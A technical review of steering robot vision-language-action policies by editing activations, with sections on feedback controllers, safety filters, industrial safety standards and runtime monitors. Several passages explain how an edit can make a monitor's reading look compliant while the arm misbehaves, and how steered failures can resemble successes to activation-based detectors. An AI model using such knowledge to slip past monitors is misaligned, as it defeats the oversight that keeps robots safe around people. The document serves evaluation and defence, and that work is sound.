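The robot chose the designated safe object in all 50 rollouts of each object task, but that result is still compatible with an unsafe choice in up to 5.8% of attempts. The unedited policy had little preference between the objects, so a small edit may have been enough. With the mug, where the policy strongly preferred the rim, the edit failed in 13 of 50 rollouts. In the oven task, the difference between 94% and 100% could easily be due to chance. The team counted an object task as successful once the robot had handled the chosen object, and did not test whether it could finish loading the blender or the oven.

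They also tried to keep the height to which π0.5 lifted a bowl while carrying it either at most 10 centimetres or at least 20. With the controller, far more rollouts met each limit and task success stayed high, although clipping the commanded motion also worked well. With value vectors, about 74% of rollouts met the upper limit but none met the lower one. This fits the earlier findings that clamping "up" neurons hardly raises the arm.

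The controller adds about 1% to computing time. Its side effects are less well known because the reported results from these experiments don't include collisions, drops or grip force.

### Why the guarantee stops at the estimate

The edit's formula guarantees that the observer's estimate ends up in the target range. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that this guarantee "concerns the observer output" and that their method does not guarantee safety. In the mug experiment, the robot still gripped the rim in 26% of rollouts, even though the edit always put the estimate in the target range.

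After an edit, the observer's estimate can differ from the robot's actual behaviour, partly because the observer learns which activations accompany a behaviour, while later layers may compute the behaviour from something else. In the numerical example, suppose that the later layers set the lift to five times the first number in x. At x = (2, 1), this gives 10 centimetres, the same as the observer's estimate. The edit raises the first number to 3.2, so the arm lifts to 5 × 3.2 = 16 centimetres, while the observer's estimate is 20.

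The observer also uses only an average over token positions, while the action expert can access each position separately. Even if the policy commands exactly the right lift, the mug may slip or a shelf may be in the way, and an estimate of height contains no information about either.

The estimate logged just after the edit will look perfect whatever the arm does. The log should therefore contain the measured height, the grasp, the object, the estimate from before the edit and the length of u.

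### Switching the edit on and off

One way to limit the edit in the microwave task is to switch "high" off well before the mug goes in, because the arm takes time to come back down. In the simple model from the hazard list, the arm settles 4 centimetres above its usual path, and the policy corrects 5% of the offset at each step. After the edit stops, the offset takes six steps, or one second at OpenVLA's usual rate, to fall below the 3 centimetres of clearance. It takes 28 steps, almost five seconds, to fall below 1 centimetre. A policy that acts in chunks also has to finish its current chunk before the correction can begin.

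The sensitive phase differs from task to task, so a time window that is safe in one task needs to be retested in the next. In one Spatial task, Jin and colleagues found that 47% of rollouts succeeded when they suppressed a feature during the last 30 steps, and none succeeded when they suppressed it for 30 earlier steps. In one Long task, suppression during the last steps did more damage, with 33% of rollouts succeeding, compared with 80% for the earlier steps. In two of the 12 tasks, suppressing the feature for the whole rollout did no harm.

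In their navigation trials, Makowski and colleagues had a human operator trigger the switch after seeing the robot fail, and they leave automatic triggering to future work. Automatic methods already exist for language models. *GAPS* (2026) describes a method that steers only when the activations line up with a chosen direction, while GAPS itself decides separately for each number in the activation whether to steer it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adapts the steering strength to the input instead of switching steering on and off. For VLAs, *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) weakens the riskiest concepts only while a harm score is above a threshold.

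A trigger that is nearly always right can still fire by mistake in most rollouts. If it fires wrongly in 2% of decisions and a rollout has 100 decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to under 0.1% if the errors were independent. But the errors will be correlated because consecutive images are nearly identical, so the evaluator has to count false alarms in real rollouts.

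*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks how the activity of one sparse-autoencoder feature per task rises and falls, and uses this history to decide when to steer. Each set of three measurements has one of six possible orders; 1, 4, 2, for example, is "lowest, highest, middle". The method compares how often each order has occurred in the rollout so far with the frequencies in 24 recorded rollouts labelled as successes or failures. It starts steering only when there is enough similar history for a comparison and the current history is closer to the failures than to the successes, and each condition has held several times in a row. It then tries a fixed set of positive and negative strengths and chooses the one that should bring the pattern closest to the successes.

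This raised task success by about 10% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 55%, in tests that included a real robot. Leaving the policy unedited in unfamiliar situations limits how often the edit can do harm. As with COAST, however, the labels record only whether the robot reached its goal.

The system also needs a default behavior for software faults. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes a method that changes how much attention a driving model gives to other road users. The method limits the size of the change and returns to the model's normal attention if anything fails. For a robot arm, returning to the unedited policy is not always safe. If the edit is keeping a mug above clutter, losing it halfway will lower the mug into the clutter. To test for this, the evaluator should switch the edit off in each phase and record what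 happens.

### Feedback inside the network

Some steering methods use a feedback controller that measures an error inside the network and adjusts the edit there to reduce it. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) apply this to world action models, which are robot policies that predict future images as well as actions. They set a desired strength for a feature and correct deviations from it layer by layer, with a penalty on large edits. They argue that adding a fixed vector can oversteer because the same vector is added even when the feature is already strong enough.

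With one layer and one feature, their approach amounts to choosing the edit u that minimises

q(e − u)² + ru²

where e is the gap to the desired strength, q is the penalty for missing it and r is the penalty for editing. The answer is u = qe / (q + r). If the penalties are equal, the edit closes half the gap. If r is a quarter of q, it closes 80%. As r approaches zero, it closes the whole gap, as Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller does. Raising r is thus a way to accept a weaker effect in return for a smaller disturbance.

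In simulation, the method made two of these models more robust to shifted cameras, displaced grippers and image noise. The feedback runs within a single computation of the next actions, so it can't react to a mug that has just touched the microwave.

### Feedback from the robot's motion

Babu and colleagues measure the robot itself. Their first controller uses PID control, a standard method in industry, which adds up three terms:

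αₜ = 4eₜ + 0.5 (e₁ + … + eₜ) + 1 (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

Here eₜ is the target height minus the gripper's actual height, in metres, and αₜ is the value at which the controller clamps all ten selected neurons. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) explains what each term does, although its own controller works across the layers of language and image models. The proportional term reacts to the present error but usually leaves some of it uncorrected. The integral term sums past errors to remove the remainder, but can cause overshoot. The derivative term reacts to changes in the error and dampens the overshoot.

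Babu and colleagues set the target to twice the gripper's initial height, so if the gripper starts at 0.5 metres, the first error is also 0.5 metres. The table assumes the arm rises by 2 centimetres and then stays there. The first step has no earlier error, so the derivative term starts at zero.

| Step | Height | Error | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
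| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 m | 0.48 m | 1.92 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 2.39 |
| 3 | 0.52 m | 0.48 m | 1.92 | 0.73 | 0 | 2.65 |

The steering strength rises even though the arm has moved in the right direction, because the sum of errors keeps growing. This is dangerous if something blocks the arm. For example, when a mug is pressed against the top of a microwave, the height error can't shrink, so the controller pushes harder at every step. Control engineers call this windup, and a common remedy is to stop adding to the sum when the output reaches its limit. On a robot arm, the controller should also stop adding to the sum when there is unexpected contact.

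Babu and colleagues cap the strength at 20, which prevents unlimited growth, but task success collapsed when the strength was fixed at 20. A useful cap would be lower than the strength at which the policy breaks down. At the lower limit of zero, the edit still clamps the neurons at zero, so the policy differs from the unedited one.

Their second controller is a small network trained with reinforcement learning. It sets a separate strength for each of the ten neurons, starting from the strengths chosen by the PID controller. Its reward adds the gripper's height (or speed) at every step to a bonus for completing the task. Its inputs are the activity of the ten neurons, the latest change in that activity, the previous strengths and the fraction of the episode that has passed. They don't include the gripper's measured height or clearance.

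The bonus must be large enough that finishing the task earns more than hovering. Suppose the gripper stays at 1.1 metres, the episode ends when the task is complete, and rewards are added up without discounting. Hovering for all 900 steps then earns 990, while finishing in 200 steps earns 220 plus the bonus. The team tried bonuses of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, and only the largest would make finishing earn more. Discounting later rewards would change these totals, but an evaluator should still check that the reward doesn't favour hovering.

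The team trained a separate network for each task, so a new task needs a new network. On a real arm, the trial and error during training could itself cause collisions.

### Did feedback preserve task success?

Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback gives a better trade-off between steering and task success. Feedback does much better than a fixed edit of strength 20, but a weak fixed edit is a fairer comparison. The table gives average task success on LIBERO and the range of changes in height and speed across the four suites.

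| | No steering | Fixed at 5 | PID | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, height steering | 71.4% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| Change in mean height | – | −16 to +5 mm | −4 to +2 mm | −28 to +6 mm |
| Success, speed steering | 71.4% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| Change in average speed | – | −0.1 to +0.6 cm/s | −0.4 to +0.5 cm/s | −0.2 to +0.1 cm/s |

The fixed edit preserved task success about as well as PID did, but neither changed the arm's height or speed by a useful amount. An edit that did almost nothing would therefore explain these results as well as working feedback would. Only the reinforcement learning controller for speed raised success by more than chance would easily produce. It was rewarded directly for completing the task, and the arm did not become faster on average. The controller seems to have learned to help the policy finish its tasks, which is useful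 but isn't evidence that it can control speed.

Knowing the strengths that the controllers applied would help to settle the matter. The supplement gives height, speed and success for every task, and computing time for each method, but not these strengths. They can't be inferred from the published formula either, because the formula is hard to reconcile with the results. In the Goal suite, the gripper's mean height under PID was about 1.06 metres. If it started at 1.1 metres, the target was 2.2 metres and the error stayed at about 1.1 metres. The strength would then have reached the cap of 20 after 29 steps and stayed there, yet success was 79% under PID, compared with 41% at a fixed strength of 20.

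Babu and colleagues give a "control horizon of 20 steps" for the PID controller but don't explain what ends after 20 steps. If the integral term covers only the last 20 errors, the steering strength in this example levels off at about 15. If the steering itself stops after 20 steps, most of each rollout ran without steering, which would explain why height and task success stayed normal.

The benefit of starting from PID is also uncertain. In the main paper, success with reinforcement learning fell from 75% to 65% without it, but the supplement's figures for the four suites average 76% with it and 71% without it.

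The best evidence for feedback comes from the simulated BridgeData tasks, where both controllers made the arm faster without making it fail more often. Without steering, the arm averaged 16.9 centimetres a second with 40% task success. It averaged 21.4 centimetres a second with 49% success under reinforcement learning, and 18.9 with 46% under PID. But the only fixed strength tested was 20, which made the arm even faster and greatly reduced task success. A weaker fixed edit might have matched the controllers.

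In the microwave task, the controller trained with reinforcement learning weakened the edit during insertion and the mug went in, but neither it nor the PID controller clearly changed the success rate compared with no steering. Over 20 rollouts per method, the robot succeeded 10 times without steering and 10 times with height steering under either controller. With speed steering, it succeeded 13 times under PID and 9 times under reinforcement learning. These differences are within chance. The learned controller also had no measurement of clearance, so it may have learned only when insertion usually happens in that task. If so, it could fail when the microwave is further away.

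An evaluator can test whether feedback matters by recording the edit's strengths in one set of rollouts and replaying them in another set with different starting positions. The replayed edit has the same strengths and timing but doesn't respond to what the arm is doing. A third set should use a constant strength equal to the recorded average. If the robot does equally well in all three sets at the same height or speed, a weak fixed edit is enough. If only the live controller avoids drops and collisions, the feedback is preventing them, and the evaluator has to test what happens when the measurements it relies on are late or wrong.

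## Limiting the robot's motion outside the model

Editing the model's activations can distort anything the robot computes from them, such as the observer's estimate in Buurmeijer and colleagues' method or a warning that the arm is too high. A physical limit should therefore use the commanded motion and measurements that don't depend on those activations, such as joint angles from the motors and distances from a depth camera.

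A safety filter operates outside the policy and changes or blocks commands that would exceed a physical limit. *Physical AI* describes a system in which the policy proposes an action and an independent mechanism authorises it. The filter needs recent measurements with known error bounds, and a fallback for when no correction works.

### From clipping to barriers

The simplest filter is clipping, which replaces any value above a maximum with the maximum. It worked well in Buurmeijer and colleagues' height tests, but clipping each coordinate separately can change the direction of a movement. If the policy commands 4 centimetres forward and 1 up, and the limit is 2 in each direction, the arm moves 2 forward and 1 up, so it climbs at 27° instead of 14°. Scaling the whole command to 2 forward and 0.5 up keeps the original direction.

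A fixed limit also ignores distance. A 2-centimetre step is harmless over an open table but not when a shelf is 1 centimetre away. A control barrier function makes the limit depend on a safety margin h, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, give the standard condition:

ḣ + αh ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is now a filter parameter, not the steering strength, that sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Of all the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter selects the one closest to the policy's own. If the robot starts with a positive margin and the condition always holds, the margin never becomes negative.

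Suppose a steered arm lifts a mug towards the top of a microwave at 15 centimetres a second. The margin is the clearance d, which shrinks at the arm's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 2 per second, the filter acts as follows:

| Clearance | Highest permitted speed | Commanded speed | Executed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 20 cm/s | 15 cm/s | 15 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 10 cm/s | 15 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
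| 3 cm | 6 cm/s | 15 cm/s | 6 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 2 cm/s | 15 cm/s | 2 cm/s |

Braking starts when the clearance is 7.5 centimetres. The clearance falls to 2.8 centimetres after half a second and 1 centimetre after a second, and in theory never reaches zero.

The arm must be able to slow down as fast as the filter requires, which is 30 centimetres per second squared at the start of this example. The filter must also run often enough. With α = 10 and six updates a second, the filter permits a movement of 1.7 times the remaining clearance in one step, so the mug could hit the top before the next update. With 20 updates a second, it permits a movement of half the clearance.

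### Checking that the arm can still stop

Reachability analysis predicts further ahead than a barrier does. It computes every position that the robot and a nearby person could occupy in the next few moments, given limits on their speed and acceleration. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check each short stretch of motion together with a stop at its end. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stop that passed, braking along its intended path.

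A safety filter that brakes the arm along its path was tested on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Every rollout broke a safety limit without the filter and none did with it, while average task success stayed at about 80%. In the sorting task, braking along the path reached 80% success, compared with 43% for a barrier filter, which often pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations had not covered.

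Braking on the path works well when the obstacle is a person who will move away. But if an edit sends the arm towards a fixed obstacle such as a shelf, the arm will stop and remain there.

When no permitted command exists, the robot needs a protective stop, which halts the arm automatically, unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers. With a steered robot, the stop should also hold the gripper's last safe command, since an edit that weakens the grip could otherwise make a stationary arm drop the mug. Restarting with the same edit active may return the arm to the same place.

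### A barrier around the gripper, wrist and forearm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a barrier filter to π0.5. At the start of a rollout, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, and the filter uses depth images to fit an ellipsoid around it. The filter then tracks the object's movement in the camera image and keeps the gripper, wrist and forearm, which are covered by five more ellipsoids, away from the object.

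The simulated test used six kinds of hazard motion, including a stationary hazard, with 624 episodes each.

| Average over the six conditions | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard disturbed by more than 1 mm (collision) | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Hazard disturbed, with recorded contact by the robot | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Task success | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Safe success | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The change in task success was not statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a change of more than three percentage points. A real SO-101 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 rollouts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

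Better perception alone would not eliminate the remaining collisions. When the hazard moved furthest, the collision rate was 22.4% with camera tracking and still 18.4% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion. The filter does not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the guarded links will move. The mathematical guarantee assumes a fixed hazard and exact measurements, so Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

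If the filter finds no permitted command, it executes the policy's original command. This is a bad default for a steered policy because the edit may have made that command dangerous. An evaluator should change the default to a stop before testing any edit.

### Restricting actions to a checked region

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses action masking, which shrinks the policy's range of actions to fit a region that the filter has checked. The filter samples joint positions near the current one, tests them for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene, and removes the parts of the region where collisions occur until the remaining region passes a statistical test.

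Suppose a joint may move by up to 0.015 radians per step, but the checked region ends at 0.005. The mask then divides every movement in that direction by three, so 0.009 becomes 0.003. A barrier that stopped movements at the edge of the region would reduce 0.009 only to 0.005. The mask also reduces an already safe movement of 0.003 to 0.001. This scaling slows the arm near obstacles and partly explains why the filter intervened in 54% of timesteps.

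The formal guarantee concerns the volume of the region:

P(share of the region in collision > ε) ≤ δ

With the published settings, ε = 2% and δ = 0.5%. Over a sequence of ten actions, the chance that at least one region exceeds the 2% limit is at most 5%. The guarantee requires an accurate copy of the scene, obstacles that stay still between updates, and a region that passes the test in time. To convert the volume into a collision risk, Beaudin and colleagues also assume that the policy samples its actions uniformly from the region.

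There may be a gap in how the paper applies the guarantee. Its sample-size formula gives about 2,120 samples at these settings, assuming the usual natural logarithm, but the paper lists 1,024.

In 200 simulated rollouts with the filter, a Franka arm was in collision for 0.02% of timesteps according to the paper's text, or 0.04% according to its results table. Both figures are far below 2%, compared with 31.3% without the filter. At about 1,060 steps per rollout, that is roughly 40 or 85 colliding steps, which could come from one rollout or from dozens. The filter lowered task success from 73% to 66%, while RAIL, an earlier filter based on reachability, lowered it to 53%.

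A real xArm7 with an obstacle in its usual path collided in all 25 runs without the filter and in none of 25 runs with it. Zero collisions in 25 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 11%.

### When the edit and the filter push in opposite directions

Neither Agarwal nor Beaudin and colleagues tested a steered policy. In the closest test, a person deliberately drove the xArm7 towards obstacles with a hand controller, and the X-Safe filter kept moving the arm away. This is encouraging because a geometric filter responds to the command regardless of what produced it.

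Steering could still weaken X-Safe's protection. An edit towards "high" pushes in the same direction at every step, so the policy's actions are no longer close to uniformly distributed. If the 2% of the region where collisions occur lies above the arm, the collision risk is higher than the guarantee implies.

Steering could also make the filter intervene more often. Agarwal's barrier corrected about a quarter of control steps even without steering. If steering kept the arm close to a shelf, the filter would have to correct the arm's motion for as long as the steering lasted.

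The worst case is a deadlock. In the microwave example, a constant edit holds the arm 4 centimetres above its usual path, but the opening leaves only 3 centimetres of clearance. The filter stops the mug in front of the microwave. At each step, the policy lowers the arm by 2 millimetres and the edit raises it by the same amount, so the mug never goes in.

Feedback can make this worse. When a filter holds the arm down, the PID controller of Babu and colleagues keeps adding to its sum of errors (windup), just as it does when a physical obstacle blocks the arm. The filter should therefore signal the controller to freeze that sum and, if the conflict lasts, to reduce the edit.

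Filters can cause deadlocks even when the policy isn't steered. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a barrier can create new resting points and endless loops in a system that would have reached its goal under its original controller. Beaudin and colleagues saw both problems. Their fallback normally moves the arm towards the centre of the checked region. When they replaced it with a stop, the arm got stuck near obstacles and success fell from 66% to 44%. On hardware, the fallback and the policy sometimes pushed in nearly opposite directions, and the arm kept moving back and forth.

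One remedy is to plan a route around the obstacle. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, added such routes to a barrier filter, but safe success rose only from 47.2% to 49.7%. The gain is about eight episodes out of 320, which could easily be due to chance.

Training the policy on more varied routes helped much more. Huang and colleagues placed an obstacle in the path of a real arm in two tasks. Adding a filter to π0.5 prevented every collision but lowered task success from 30% to 5% in one task and from 45% to 5% in the other. When they replaced three quarters of the direct demonstrations with curved and sideways routes, the filtered robot succeeded in 65% and 75% of rollouts. A steered policy may need similar training, since both steering and the filter can move the arm away from positions covered in training.

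To find such conflicts, an evaluator should run the robot from the same starting states in all four combinations of edit on or off and filter on or off. For each rollout, the evaluator should record the share of steps the filter corrected, the size of the corrections and any period without progress. If the robot stalls only when both are on, the cause is their interaction.

### A filter that reads the policy's attention

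A filter has to exempt the object that the robot is meant to grasp, or the gripper could not reach it. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this object from the policy's attention. In π0.5, they use one attention head in layer 12, which shows how strongly the action positions attend to each part of the camera image. The target is the object with the most attention relative to its size, summed over recent steps. The filter treats everything else as an obstacle, and if no object scores clearly highest, it treats them all as obstacles.

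On SafeLIBERO's static scenes, the attention filter lowered the average collision rate from 82% to 27%. A filter given the obstacle's true position at the start lowered it to 21%. When obstacles moved during the rollout, the attention filter's rate was still 27%, while the other filter's rose to 71% because its position information was out of date.

Steering could mislead this filter, although nobody has tested it. A head's attention to image part i depends on a score:

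sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √n

where q comes from the residual stream at an action position, kᵢ comes from the image part, and n is their length. Leaving out normalisation, adding αv to the stream before layer 12 changes the score by α(Wv) · kᵢ / √n, where W is the matrix that produces q. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score. If the mug scores 2 and a knife scores 1, the mug gets 2.7 times as much attention. An edit that raises only the knife's score by 2 reverses the ratio. The filter would then exempt the knife and guard the mug.

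What follows depends on where the arm goes. If the edit also redirects the arm to the knife, the filter lets it through. If the arm still reaches for the mug, the filter blocks the correct grasp. An edit after layer 12 is less likely to affect the target reading, so the filter could still stop an arm that such an edit sends to the knife. (In π0.5, the changed actions do enter the next refinement pass, so even a late edit isn't completely separate.)

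The evaluator can compare the targets selected with and without the edit on the same recorded images. A safer design would take the target from the task instruction and a separate object detector, or read the attention from an unsteered copy of the policy. The copy would probably need its own processor, because one pass took 243 milliseconds on the team's hardware and the robot needs a new chunk of actions every 400 milliseconds.

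This filter has other gaps that matter for steering. It protects only the gripper end of the arm. It also passes the gripper's open-or-close command through unchanged, so the gripper can still open even when the filter finds no safe movement and stops the arm.

### Harmful motions that a geometric filter permits

A geometric filter checks only where the arm goes, so a steered robot can still do harm within the allowed space. It can pick up the wrong object, as the UR10e did after Grant and colleagues swapped two blocks, or close the microwave before putting the mug in. Agarwal's filter guards one named hazard, so it would allow a smooth grasp of any other object on the table. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model misidentified the hazard, so the filter guarded the wrong object.

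The carried object also needs protection. An ellipsoid around the gripper may clear the microwave while a mug held below or in front of the gripper does not. *VLPSA* (2026) extends the protected shape to an object once the robot has grasped it.

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, points out that geometric filters also don't predict contact forces or how objects will move when pushed. Bolla's alternative runs the policy's next actions in an exact copy of the simulation and, if they break a rule, tries 15 other samples from the policy and two short lifting motions. This raised the share of violation-free episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and a harder version of it. But the search took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first choice was unsafe, and the robot needs a decision every quarter of a second. A median error of about 3 millimetres in the objects' positions removed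 70% of the benefit in one suite. With a steered policy, all 16 samples would come from the same edited model, so they might all be unsafe.

To enforce the order of steps, the evaluator can turn the preconditions from the log check into interlocks outside the model. For example, an interlock can keep the gripper closed until a sensor detects that the mug is resting on a surface. Interlocks need measurements of the objects, and each covers only the mistake it was written to prevent.

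### Speed, distance and force near people

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its second part covers complete robot applications, from design to disposal (ISO, 2025). The table of contents lists speed-limit monitoring, monitored standstill, protective stops, minimum distances and a risk assessment for contact between robot and operator. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that work beside people. Two of the standard's approaches matter most for a steered arm.

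With speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to stop before a person can touch it, so the distance it must keep depends on how far both move before the arm stops. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second needs another 0.2 seconds to stop. The person covers 48 centimetres and the arm 5, so the system must trigger the stop while they are at least 53 centimetres apart, plus a margin for measurement error. If an edit towards "fast" doubles the arm's speed and the braking force stays the same, the 53 centimetres becomes 95.

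Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people if the contact stays below limits for pain and injury. The limits depend on the body part and on whether the contact is a brief impact or clamping. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes a study with the University of Mainz that mapped pain thresholds by pressing a small plunger against people's bodies. The detailed requirements are in the standard, which ISO sells. The evaluator has to apply the limits for every body part the robot could reach.

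Römer and colleagues express such limits as kinetic energy. The last column gives the equivalent speeds for an arm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms at impact, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move away | 0.265 J | 51 cm/s |
| Hand, clamped | 0.014 J | 12 cm/s |
| Eye, free to move away | 0.001 J | 3 cm/s |

Even without steering, OpenVLA averages about 15 centimetres a second in LIBERO, which would be too fast where a hand could get trapped. The speed monitor therefore has to enforce the lower speed limit there, whatever speed the steered model commands.

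The monitor must also be reliable. *More safety for humans and machines*, by the sensor manufacturer SICK, explains that the new edition sets a required performance level for each safety function according to its risk. A speed limit written into the policy's software would be hard to qualify to the required level, which is another reason to keep the limit separate from the policy.

The ISO standard excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access, so it does not cover a robot that puts mugs into a microwave at home.

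## Monitoring a steered robot while it works

A monitor checks for problems that a safety filter does not block, such as a stall or a skipped step, and raises an alarm, ideally before any harm occurs. On a steered robot, it should cover four levels, because the arm can do the wrong thing even when the steering edit runs exactly as specified.

| Level | What to record | Example of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
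| Edit | Layer, strength, relative size, time active | "High" is still on when the mug reaches the microwave |
| Activations | Distance from those in successful runs with the same edit | The distance exceeds 99% of those runs |
| Actions | Jerk, and difference from the unsteered command | The edit opens the gripper during carrying |
| World | Clearance, contact force, speed, order of steps | The gripper rises without the mug |

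The size of the edit is the easiest of these to check. If it is zero when the edit should be active, the hook is probably disconnected.

Distance in activation space is harder to interpret because steering moves the activations on purpose. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, divides the deviation along each direction by its usual spread. Suppose an edit adds 2 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. This moves the activations four standard deviations, even if the arm does what the user wanted. If the standard deviation were 4, the same edit would move them only half a standard deviation, whatever its effect on the arm. The comparison runs therefore need to use the same edit at the same strength.

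Among the action signals, the difference from the unsteered command is probably the most informative. Computing it requires a second, unsteered pass through the policy with the same images and starting noise, and there may be time for that. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer GR00T model that needed 54 milliseconds per pass. Each set of actions lasted 400 milliseconds in simulation and 120 on their real arm, so the real arm would leave barely enough time for a second pass.

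The edit is meant to make the steered and unsteered commands differ in some ways. With "high", the monitor should allow for a vertical difference and watch for differences in grip, tilt and sideways motion. A lasting vertical difference can still reveal a problem. In the microwave example, the arm looks steady once it has settled too high, but the unsteered command still points down at every step, which shows that the edit is cancelling the policy's correction.

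Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, reveals abrupt motion that an average speed does not show, but it is sensitive to noise. At 20 readings a second, the calculation multiplies differences in position by 20³, or 8,000, so an error of 1 millimetre in a single reading appears as a jerk of up to 24 metres per second cubed. Smoothing the readings reduces this error but adds a short delay.

A steered robot can move smoothly and still go to the wrong place. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a Mahalanobis distance at the last layer with a check for erratic behaviour, which tests whether successive action chunks match where they overlap. A constant edit may push every chunk the same way, so the chunks would still match even though the motion was wrong. The arm that Grant and colleagues sent to an object's old position might well have passed this second check.

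### Why the edit's own estimate can't show compliance

Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller edits the activations so that the observer's estimate is guaranteed to fall in the target range. A monitor that checked the estimate after the edit would therefore not have raised an alarm when the robot gripped the mug by the rim.

Failure detectors that read activations have the same problem, though it is less obvious. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* moves activations towards those of successful rollouts. When steered rollouts succeeded, their activations followed the usual path of a success, but when they failed, their activations either returned to the usual path of a failure or stayed partly shifted towards success. A detector at that layer would probably catch the failures that returned to the usual failure path, but it could miss the others because steering made their activations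 look more like those of a success.

An edit affects monitors that read later layers, because those layers compute from the edited activations. In a policy like π0.5, an edit to the action expert also reaches the expert's earlier layers at the next refinement pass. The vision-language part runs before the action expert, so the edit affects its activations only through new images and robot measurements. The vision-language part is therefore a reasonable place to monitor an action-expert edit. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) reads task progress from this part of π0.5 with linear probes and looks for departures from the expected progress. Training the probes requires only successful demonstrations. An edit towards "slow" would cause a departure even when it works, so the expected progress has to come from steered runs.

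If the edit is in the vision-language part, as in Buurmeijer and colleagues' experiments, the monitor has to use an earlier layer, an unsteered copy of the policy or a sensor outside the policy. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) includes an external monitor that uses a separate vision-language model to detect from camera images whether the robot is in a failure state. Editing the policy can't change that model's activations, but the model and the policy may depend on the same camera, so a blocked view could cause errors in both.

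An evaluator can quickly test whether a monitor is independent of the edit by replaying the same recorded images and robot measurements with the edit on and off. Because the inputs are identical, any change in the monitor's reading comes from the edit.

### Which signals warn of a collision

AUROC, the usual measure of a warning signal, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose two dangerous moments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The dangerous moment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An uninformative signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. A value well below 0.5 means the signal tends to fall when danger rises.

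Pham and colleagues compared how well different signals predicted whether an agent would collide within its next three moves. They used the six unsteered navigation agents from their collision study, in the setting where walls block the agent. The depth signal is the clearance that the next forward step would leave. Movement history records whether the agent has already got stuck at the same position and heading. The policy's own signals are the uncertainty of its choice, the gap between its two best options and its probability of stopping.

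| Agent | Depth | Movement history | Policy's own signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.42 to 0.67 |
| ETPNav | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.49 to 0.56 |
| OmniNav | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| StreamVLN | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| CMA | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.30 to 0.52 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.78 | 0.93 | About 0.41 |

*AUROC on the R2R-CE benchmark.*

The lowest figure, 0.30, is for CMA's probability of stopping. Reversing that signal would give a respectable 0.70, but ETPNav's probability of stopping scores 0.52, so reversing it would not help. A monitor based on these outputs would need separate calibration for each agent, and perhaps for each edit.

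Movement history looks best here partly because stuck agents repeat the same failed move. It can't predict the first contact at a new position, which on a robot arm may be the one that breaks something. At positions where the agent had not yet been stuck, depth scored between 0.71 and 0.85, and the policy's signals scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

These tests used only the policies' final scores, so hidden activations might predict collisions better. The tests were also run in simulation, with unsteered policies. Still, the case for using a depth camera to monitor a steered arm is stronger than it appears from the table alone, because editing the policy can't alter what the camera measures.

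### Do failure detectors keep their thresholds under steering?

Several groups have trained detectors on a VLA's activations. The best-known, *SAFE* (NeurIPS 2025), trains a small network on the last layer's activations to distinguish successful rollouts from failed ones. On tasks left out of training, its two versions averaged AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 in simulation. Distance-based methods scored 0.58 to 0.74, and methods based on the policy's uncertainty about its action tokens scored 0.54 to 0.62.

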